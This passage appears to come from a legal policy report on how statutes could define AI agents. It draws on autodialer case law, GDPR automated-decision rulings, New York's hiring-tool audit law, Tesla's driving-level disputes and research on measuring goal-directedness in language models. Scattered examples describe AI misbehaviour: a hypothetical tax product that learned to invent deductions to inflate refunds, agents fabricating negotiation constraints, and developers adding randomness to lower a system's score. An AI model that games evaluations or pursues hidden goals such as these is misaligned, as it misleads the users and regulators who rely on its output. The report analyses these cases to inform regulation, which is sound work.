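In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, read "capacity" to include functions that a device could gain through added software. This made it harder for telemarketers to escape the Act by leaving out a feature until they needed it. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other businesses challenged this reading, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set it aside in *ACA International v. FCC* in March 2018.

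The court reasoned that a smartphone can become an autodialer if its owner downloads an app. On the FCC's reading, it therefore already has the capacity to be one, so every smartphone counts as an autodialer, even if its owner never installs the app. The court gave the example of someone who gets a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texts her an invitation. Under that reading, the text would break federal law unless she had consented beforehand. The judges did not believe that Congress had meant to restrict the phones most Americans carry.

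The court also suggested that capacity is better judged by how much work it takes to make the device function as an autodialer, from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment from top to bottom, than by the labels "present" and "potential". It noted another possible reading, which the challengers had not argued for. Because the Act restricts making a call "using" an autodialer, it might apply only when the caller actually uses the automatic dialling function. Under that reading, the invitation would be lawful whatever the smartphone's capacity.

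A law that defined an AI agent by its capacity to act would run into the same difficulty the FCC did. Someone can turn the tax chatbot into the filing product by writing a scaffold, which is closer to installing an app than to rebuilding a telephone. A definition that counted such additions would probably cover every capable language model on sale.

Once the FCC's interpretation was gone, lower courts had to decide for themselves what counted as an autodialer. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall Ruling* (2018) reports that within weeks, a federal court in Nevada held that a "Manual Clicker Application", in which workers click on the recipients they want to dial, was not an autodialer. The large "Submit" button on the tax product appeals to its maker for the same reason, because a human click could keep the product outside a legal definition.

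The U.S. Supreme Court settled a different point about the definition in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received automatic texts from Facebook about logins to an account he had never created. Facebook took his number from a database rather than generating it at random or in sequence. A federal appeals court in California had held that the Act covers any system that can automatically dial stored numbers. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that the Act's words about a number generator apply to both storing and producing numbers, so equipment that uses no such generator is not an autodialer.

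Much of the opinion is about grammar, such as what a comma implies about the words before it. But the justices also worried that Duguid's reading would classify virtually all modern mobile phones as autodialers. The Court thought he was taking "a chainsaw" to a problem for which Congress had chosen "a scalpel", as the law firm McGuireWoods recounts.

Duguid argued that an ordinary phone would not count as automatic because it needs human intervention to place a call. The Court rejected this argument in a footnote, reasoning that every device needs some human intervention, if only from the person who programs it. It declined to decide "how much automation is too much". A legislature that regulates "autonomous" systems without saying how much human involvement takes a system outside the definition would leave courts with a similar question. They may well refuse to answer it, or look for another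 element of the definition on which to decide the case.

The element that the Court did rely on, the number generator, was already out of date. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, calls it an obsolescent technology. Telemarketers with good customer lists have little reason to dial at random. Duguid had also made this point, and the Court replied that it could not rewrite the Act for modern technology. NDTV reported that two Democratic lawmakers, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, accused the Court of allowing companies to assault the public with unwanted calls and texts "around the clock".

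Within three years, the autodialer definition proved first too broad and then too narrow. The word "capacity" could have covered every smartphone, and the number generator requirement then excluded software that automatically texts millions of people from a list. The requirement specified a mechanism that a company could replace while keeping the behaviour that people object to, as did the "stochastic" condition in California's first draft of SB 1106.

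Another part of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act has been easier to apply to new technology. It restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that this covers voices generated by AI. Congress did not have to amend the law, because the phrase describes what the person answering the phone hears, whatever technology produces it.

### Credit scores and decisions "based solely on automated processing"

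The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulates some decisions according to how they are made. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the right to have a person step in and the right to contest the result.

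The word "solely" seems to let organisations escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In joint guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities warned organisations against fabricating human involvement and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a reviewer ever uses that authority.

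The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it made no decisions itself and that its customers decided on contracts.

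In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This closed a gap in the right to an explanation. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, had argued that only the lender made a "decision". If so, OQ, the loan applicant, could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because SCHUFA had made no decision to explain and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

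The CJEU reached this result by taking the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- There must be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
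- The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and this was enough.

The Court said little about the loan officer. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, so it easily met the second condition, and the Court considered the lender's reliance on the score under the third. The Court therefore didn't have to decide how much thought an officer must give an application before the bank's own decision stops being "solely" automated. The judgment prevents a scoring company from escaping the rules by arguing that its customers make the final decision, but it leaves largely unresolved the older problem of people who rubber-stamp automated results.

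The CJEU read Article 22 broadly because it reasoned that, if the score were only a preparatory step, organisations could circumvent the article by dividing the work between them. A statute that attached duties only to the system that takes the final step would encourage developers of AI agents to try the same thing, by having one system recommend an action and another company's software carry it out.

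A drawback of this solution is that SCHUFA's legal position now depends on how other companies behave. Suppose that one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, and another treats the score as one of five factors and often lends anyway. SCHUFA performs the same calculation for both, but on the Court's reasoning it makes a decision about the first bank's customers and probably not about the second's. SCHUFA may not know which bank is which. The judgment does not set a percentage for "draws strongly", and a question raised in a commentary on Mondaq is what the phrase means in practice and which features of a lender's conduct could show it.

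A regulator could at least use a bank's records to count how often people with low scores received a loan. If they almost never did, the score was probably decisive. The count would not prove this, because an officer who reviewed each file carefully and kept agreeing with an accurate score would produce the same records as one who never opened a file. To tell them apart, the regulator would need to know what the officers looked at and for how long, or how they responded to scores that were obviously wrong.

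### New York's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that assists human decisions as well as software that replaces them, which should have avoided the trouble with "solely". Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The statutory definition, quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), covers computational processes that issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. A tool meets the definition only if employers use this output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

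The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to explain "substantially". Under its rule, a tool qualifies in only three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

*New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), a report by the New York State Society of CPAs, notes that the original proposal would have covered most AI hiring tools.

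Companies can easily avoid the second situation. A company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each needs an audit, but it can avoid one by weighing all three equally, because the score then no longer counts for more than any other criterion. This would change hardly any applicant's result and would not require changing the software. Since the weights may exist only in a recruiter's head, the company might need to change only its description of how it hires.

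*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, looked at how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

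The study does not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have concluded that its tool was not covered. It might be waiting for an auditor or have chosen to keep its audit private. It might also have emailed its notices to applicants, or published everything on a page that the students failed to find. Only some of these are violations, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers who complied, but they could not calculate a compliance rate because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

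The sample was also limited, because it came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates and the search began less than four months after the law took effect. But later counts are still low. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate. This comparison suggests widespread avoidance but doesn't prove it, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

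Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. One company published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. This is no defence under Local Law 144, although Article 22 of the GDPR does apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Jacob Metcalf, one of the study's authors, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the law gave employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it covered them, according to NYSSCPA.

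Employers also had a good reason to stay outside the law's scope, because a published audit can be used against them. Audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies have treated ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below that level. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably make the tools look fairer than they are, although the researchers say they cannot prove it.

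Some employers stopped using the software. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. This is a success only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, and the law requires no data about them.

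In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The city depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible.

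Poor administration could explain only part of this. Better training would have caught more of the 17 problems, and a working hotline would have brought in more complaints. But an applicant who never learns that software ranked her would not know to complain, and checking published audits cannot uncover an employer that wrongly decided it did not need one. To find that employer, an official would have to ask how its recruiters use the score.

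The city has promised to do more of this. DLA Piper reports that the city accepted most of the recommendations and will interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, contrast the gaps in New York's enforcement with Illinois law, which since January has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use. Under a ban on discrimination, an employer probably has less to gain from arguing about how much weight it gave a score.

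New York's experience also helps explain why California's Government Code defines an automated decision system with the phrase "assist or replace" and omits "substantially". California's definition covers more tools that are harmless, but an employer cannot avoid it by giving a tool's output less weight.

### Driving levels and the maker's intent

A regulator who cannot observe how people use a product might prefer to ask the company what it designed the product to do. The automotive industry classifies driving automation this way, using the six levels in J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards organisation SAE International.

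| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it fails | Need not take over |
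| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not take over |

The important boundary for the law is between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system. A car may steer, brake and change lanes identically at either level. J3016 therefore states that a level expresses the manufacturer's design intention, and that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify it.

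This makes sense for engineers, because the levels specify who is supposed to be watching the road. An hour of perfect driving does not show that a car does not need supervision, and a Level 2 car does not become a Level 3 car because its driver falls asleep.

But California attached legal consequences to the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3. A company that wants to test a vehicle at Level 3 or above on public roads needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must report collisions and disengagements of the automation. Level 2 features require none of this. Companies therefore had a reason to prefer the Level 2 classification, and those that wanted it also supplied the main evidence for deciding whether it applied.

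In October 2020 Tesla began releasing a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to some customers. The software could steer through city streets, but Tesla told the DMV that it was at Level 2 and that it expected the final release to be as well. The DMV accepted this at first, so customers could try out the software on public roads without the permit that a company testing a Level 3 car would have needed. By January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations.

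The DMV eventually took action in July 2022, accusing Tesla of misleading advertising. Tesla's website had described a system designed to make short and long trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat. The company pointed to disclaimers elsewhere saying that its features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. Still, the description sounds much more like Level 4 than Level 2. If a category depends on what the maker intends, a regulator has to decide which of the maker's statements to believe, and Tesla had given customers a very different impression from the one it gave the DMV.

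In December 2025, California's DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to comply first. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and that its licences would not be suspended. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced software. It has gone to court to overturn the finding.

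The dispute changed what Tesla calls its software, but it did not decide whether the software was at Level 2 or require Tesla to change how the cars drive. An advertising case was the natural route for the DMV because Tesla's statements were public and a court could compare them with the product. Establishing what Tesla's engineers intended would have been much harder. They might have intended both supervision now and full autonomy after enough updates, and J3016 has no level for that combination.

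Federal regulators made more progress by paying less attention to a car's level of automation. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. The agency could act on unsafe cars whatever their classification, so it could accept that drivers were supposed to supervise and still examine whether the design made them likely to do so.

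The AI Act's reliance on intended purpose carries a similar risk, although the European Commission's draft guidelines limit it.

### Intent, present function or capacity

The three tests fail in different ways because they draw on different evidence. The table applies each test to the tax product as its maker sells it, with the approval steps switched on.

| Test | Evidence | Classification of the tax product | Characteristic failure |
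|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker intends | Manuals, marketing, design documents | Assistant | The maker writes the evidence, and the label stays the same when the use changes |
| What the system does now | Logs, settings, users' habits | Assistant for some customers, agent for others | The classification varies from customer to customer, and outsiders cannot see it |
| What someone could make it do | Tests and attempts at modification | Agent | Almost everything qualifies, including products that nobody will modify |

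An official can test for intent before anyone buys the product, which is a great practical advantage. She can't observe present function until the product has users, and by then some of the harm may have happened. She can also test capacity in advance, but she first has to decide how much effort to put into modifying the product, because a skilled programmer with a month will find capacities that an official with an afternoon won't.

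How badly a test fails also depends on what the law does with the result. The FCC's broad reading of "capacity" looked absurd largely because each text could cost $500. If the only consequence of owning an autodialer had been an entry in a register, the court might have worried less about smartphones. The E-SIGN Act's very broad definition of an electronic agent causes little trouble because meeting it has few consequences. A legislature can therefore use capacity if the duties are light, but heavy duties will push courts to narrow the definition, perhaps by relying on an element as accidental as the number generator.

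The appeals court's remark about switches and reconstruction suggests a position between counting only what a product does now and counting everything it could be modified to do. The tax product's approval setting is a switch. If the accountant can turn it off in a minute, it makes sense to treat the product as one that files returns unattended, regardless of the instructions in its manual. Retraining the model to plan over many steps is closer to reconstruction, and few people would classify a chatbot by what it might become after that. The scaffold is in between. Adding one takes more than a click, but a competent programmer could write a simple one in a day, and once she has published it, anyone else can install it almost as easily as an app.

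## Can goal-directedness be measured well enough for a statute?

A regulator who could measure how strongly a system pursues goals would not have to rely on its maker's account of its purpose. Researchers have proposed several such measures, many of which build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Assuming that a chess engine wants to win helps us predict its moves, but we can predict a stone's fall from gravity without assuming that it wants to reach the ground.

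This idea is attractive for a statute because an official can test predictions without settling whether a machine really wants anything. She would still need a procedure that gives the same result when someone else follows it, and a score that is related to the harm the legislature is worried about.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the tax office rebuilt its website so that the "Submit" command deleted a return instead of filing it. A script that always runs the same steps would keep issuing the command, while an agent that aimed to get the return filed would try something else once it could detect the change.

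This test comes close to what people ordinarily mean by acting for a purpose, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that answer depends on how the analyst diagrams the situation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the analyst must mark some variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which the world and the system work, and treat the rest as ordinary events. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse looking for cheese, but none in another diagram of the same mouse that lacks these marks. A company and a regulator could therefore diagram the tax product differently and each get the answer it wanted.

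### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Here the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
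2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success.
3. Find the member of this family that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the predictive score of someone who guesses uniformly among the options.

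For a single decision, the behaviours in the second step all have the same form. If the mouse is in situation $s$, it chooses option $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]$ is the utility it can expect from that option. These are the "soft-optimal" policies (a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation). The number $\beta$ represents competence. At zero the mouse chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the better option more and more reliably. For a series of decisions, the calculation runs backwards from the last one, so that each choice takes account of those that follow.

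With $n$ options, the score of the mouse's actual policy $\pi$ is then

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The first logarithm is high when the model gave a high probability to what the mouse did, and the second is the score for blind guessing. The result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best-fitting $\beta$ | Average log-probability of its moves | Gain over guessing |
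|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 0 | 1 bit |
| 95% | 1.47 | −0.29 | 0.71 bits |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.72 | 0.28 bits |

The score for the 80% row, for example, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.72. Guessing scores −1, so the gain is 0.28.

A mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five looks fairly purposeful, yet it scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. A statute with a threshold of half a bit would not cover the mouse until it succeeded about 89% of the time. The last row shows that a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because the calculation tests only whether the link between its moves and the cheese could be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such behaviour a negative score. A regulator might prefer to leave it positive, since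 software that reliably works against its user's interests deserves attention too.

### A perfect thermostat gets the top score

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system gets the highest possible goal-directedness score if it always takes the uniquely best option. The maximum for a choice between two options is 1 bit. A thermostat scores 1 bit if it always turns the heating on or off according to which keeps the room closer to the chosen temperature. A program that tries to move its owner's savings abroad but takes the right step only 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits.

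Adding up the scores over many decisions does not help. A thermostat that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year, so its score could total up to 525,600 bits. Dividing by the number of decisions gives 1 bit per decision, which is still the maximum. The score doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be, whether it leaves someone cold for an evening or destroys their house.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random, and they regard goal-directedness as a critical element in many concerns about AI. A legislature that used the score as its trigger would treat one element of danger as the whole. The trigger would also be over-inclusive in Schuett's sense, because it would cover thermostats. Drafters could exclude them by adding a condition about what a system can change, such as money or legal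 rights, but coverage would then depend mostly on that condition rather than on the score.

### Noise, easy goals and unknown goals

The researchers tried the measure in a small simulated world, a grid of four squares by ten with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in the top right corner. Wind sometimes blows the agent one square further up than it intended. In one experiment they made the agent take random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. Its score for pursuing the true goal fell from 2.4 at 10% randomness to almost nothing at 70%. (Scores can exceed 1 because they add up over many moves.)

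In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal. The agent scored 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

Across the two experiments, an optimal agent scored 37.8, while one that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4. This is a problem for a legal category that gives low-scoring systems lighter duties, because a developer could perhaps get a far lower score by making its system act at random occasionally.

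All of this assumes the official already knows which goal to test for. For cases where she doesn't, MacDermott and colleagues let a computer search for one. They represent the utility function as a small neural network and adjust it, together with $\beta$, until the resulting policy best predicts the observed behaviour. This method was much more robust. The agent with 10% random moves scored 26.1 instead of 2.4, and enlarging the goal made little difference, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal.

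The search can find a goal that fits fairly well and miss one that fits better, so its result is only a lower bound on goal-directedness. A low score would mean that nobody had found a goal, and a company wanting to sell its product as passive would have no reason to search hard.

To compute the score, the evaluator also has to be able to run other policies in the same environment, because records of what the system did are not enough. For the tax product, this would mean building a simulated tax office with simulated clients and banks. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in large, realistic settings. But they also prove a theorem that makes the work easier. If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate step, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. So if the product can influence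 a client's refund only through the figures on the return, the evaluator can study the figures without waiting for the refund.

### Does the answer depend on who is measuring?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score describes how well a system fits a model that somebody chose, rather than a property of the system itself.

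Some of their counterexamples matter little for the law. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Random wandering gets it there as reliably as any plan, so nobody could tell whether the mouse was trying to get there. If both directions lead to the same outcome in the model, the score is zero. A regulator can accept that score because a system that cannot influence an outcome poses no threat to that outcome.

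Their point about the precision of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or only to stop being hungry. Similarly, the tax product might aim for an accurate return, an accurate return before the deadline, or the largest refund the tax office will accept. For most clients, it would behave the same way under all three goals. An official would have to find the unusual clients for whom its behaviour would differ, and she would have to think of the third goal before she could test for it.

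The choice of variables can change the score even when everyone agrees on the goal. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese and follows its nose, which is wrong a fifth of the time. The mouse scores 0.28 bits if the evaluator compares its moves with the cheese's true position, but a full bit if she compares them with what it smelled, because it always follows the scent. Both calculations are correct. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence and give the extreme case of measuring a system against its own actions, where any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

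Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculation becomes much harder when there are two mice. If they compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An auction bidding bot always faces this problem because its best bid depends on its rivals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking for goals inside the system would avoid these choices, because different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifier may be at fault.

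Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right about objectivity, the law could still use a measure of goal-directedness. No car has a single true fuel consumption figure, but the official figure is useful because every manufacturer has to follow the same driving cycle, which regulators chose. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may have practical value, as long as people state the assumptions openly and use the measures only in appropriate settings. For a statute, someone other than the company must therefore fix the outcomes, the test environment and the passing score in advance. Otherwise each company will choose the variables that make its product look passive.

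The comparison with cars also shows how narrow such a standard would have to be. All cars do roughly the same job, so one driving cycle can test them all, but a tax product and a coding agent share no environment and few outcomes. A regulator could define a test of whether tax software claims deductions that the client's records don't support, but could not use that test on anything else. The dependence on an observer is therefore a less serious problem than the one raised by the thermostat example, because an agreed convention lets everyone get the same score for the same product but does not make a high score a sign of danger.

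### Measurements on language models

Researchers have also begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, with methods that need less mathematics. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate effort from ability, because a model that fails may have tried as hard as it could. Their score is

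$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of a handful of simulated blocks. It can measure the blocks, but each reading is off by around a tenth of the block's height, so it should measure each one several times and average the readings. The researchers first tested how well the model measured when that was all it had to do. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. For example, if random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres and the model's measuring skill should give 18, a tower of 17 gains 2 of the expected 3 centimetres, for a score of about 0.67.

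In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions they also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks.

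The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current products. The method matters more here, because it can contradict the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. The mouse with the unreliable nose makes full use of the nose it has, so it scores 1, the maximum, on this definition. On their measure, it scored only 0.28 of a possible 1 bit when the evaluator compared its moves with the true position of the cheese. A statute that said only "highly goal-directed" would leave a court to choose between the two measures.

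The definition also concerns goals that someone gives the model. A chatbot that works hard on a user's crossword and a coding agent that works hard at breaking into a bank would both score well. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems that use unethical or unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal, but their blocks tasks do not test whether a model would refuse such means.

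*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) looks for goals both in a model's behaviour and inside the model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, move through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares to a goal square, and compared each move with the best one. The model chose worse moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

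They then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

The model was drawn to a key that nobody had asked it to collect, which is a small example of behavior a regulator would want to know about. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so a score based on success alone would not have revealed the attraction. The researchers noticed it because they had placed the key and were looking for the effect. They also knew the best route through every maze, whereas nobody can list the best possible moves for many coding or tax tasks.

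Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the maze from inside the model, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This counts against the stronger suspicion that goals leave no usable traces inside a system. But the researchers had told the model its goal and knew what to look for, so an inspector looking for an undisclosed goal has a harder job.

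### How courts infer intent

Some lawyers think the technical difficulties matter less than they seem to, because courts have never been able to observe intentions either. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, which courts infer from conduct and context. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man said he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Corporations have no minds, but courts still convict them of crimes that require intent, by attributing to them what their employees knew and did.

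Gervais and Nay report two experiments to show that AI agents now produce the kinds of conduct from which courts infer purpose. In the first, an agent had to build a web server despite repeated obstacles, such as withheld permissions and corrupted files. Over 50 trials, it tried new approaches and rarely repeated a failed command. It sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time and made up budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

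The changes of approach are better evidence than the constancy of the goal. A thermostat also keeps the same goal, but it has no second method to try when the boiler fails. Gervais and Nay disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering. They present this as a further sign of autonomy, but an opposing lawyer would point out that an AI system therefore produced the first assessment of the evidence.

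They would have courts hold the people and companies behind an AI system responsible, rather than treat the system as a person. They recommend that courts and regulators weigh five factors when deciding whether an AI system's conduct counts as intentional: its autonomy and initiative, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is used. The last three have little to do with goals. The threshold can also differ between areas of law, so the same behaviour might count as intentional in a suit for damages but not in a criminal trial.

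Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use three properties of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it: its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care the developer took. They would look for goals in technical records, such as the reward function (the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training) or fine-tuning examples. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe, while rewarding it for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence.

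Records of what a developer rewarded are more reliable than a score, but a system may not pursue what was rewarded. The tax product learned to inflate refunds even though its reward function included only users' ratings. Reading the function would not have revealed that goal, which the EU's AI Act calls an implicit objective.

### Judging a past act and classifying a product before sale

Mukherjee and Chang call their framework an "ex post evidentiary tool" for courts to use after harm has occurred, and contrast it with rules that developers must follow beforehand, such as the AI Act. Gervais and Nay address regulators as well as courts, but most of their examples also involve disputes over past events. An official who must classify a product before it is sold is in a weaker position than a judge.

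By the time a case about the tax product reaches court, the plaintiff has named a goal. She says, for example, that the product invented deductions to enlarge refunds. The court can use a particular set of returns and their logs to test whether that goal explains the returns better than carelessness or chance does. This resembles the easier of MacDermott and colleagues' two calculations, in which the evaluator already knows which goal to test. The official has no complaint to start from, so she would have to search for any goal the product might pursue with any client. If she found none, she would have only a lower bound on the product's goal-directedness.

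Harm also largely determines which systems a court has to examine. Nobody sues over a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature, so it doesn't matter in court that a test for purposeful conduct would count the thermostat as purposeful. An official classifying systems before sale has no harm yet to distinguish the thermostat from a program that moves its owner's savings, and would have to put both in the same class or find another way to tell them apart.

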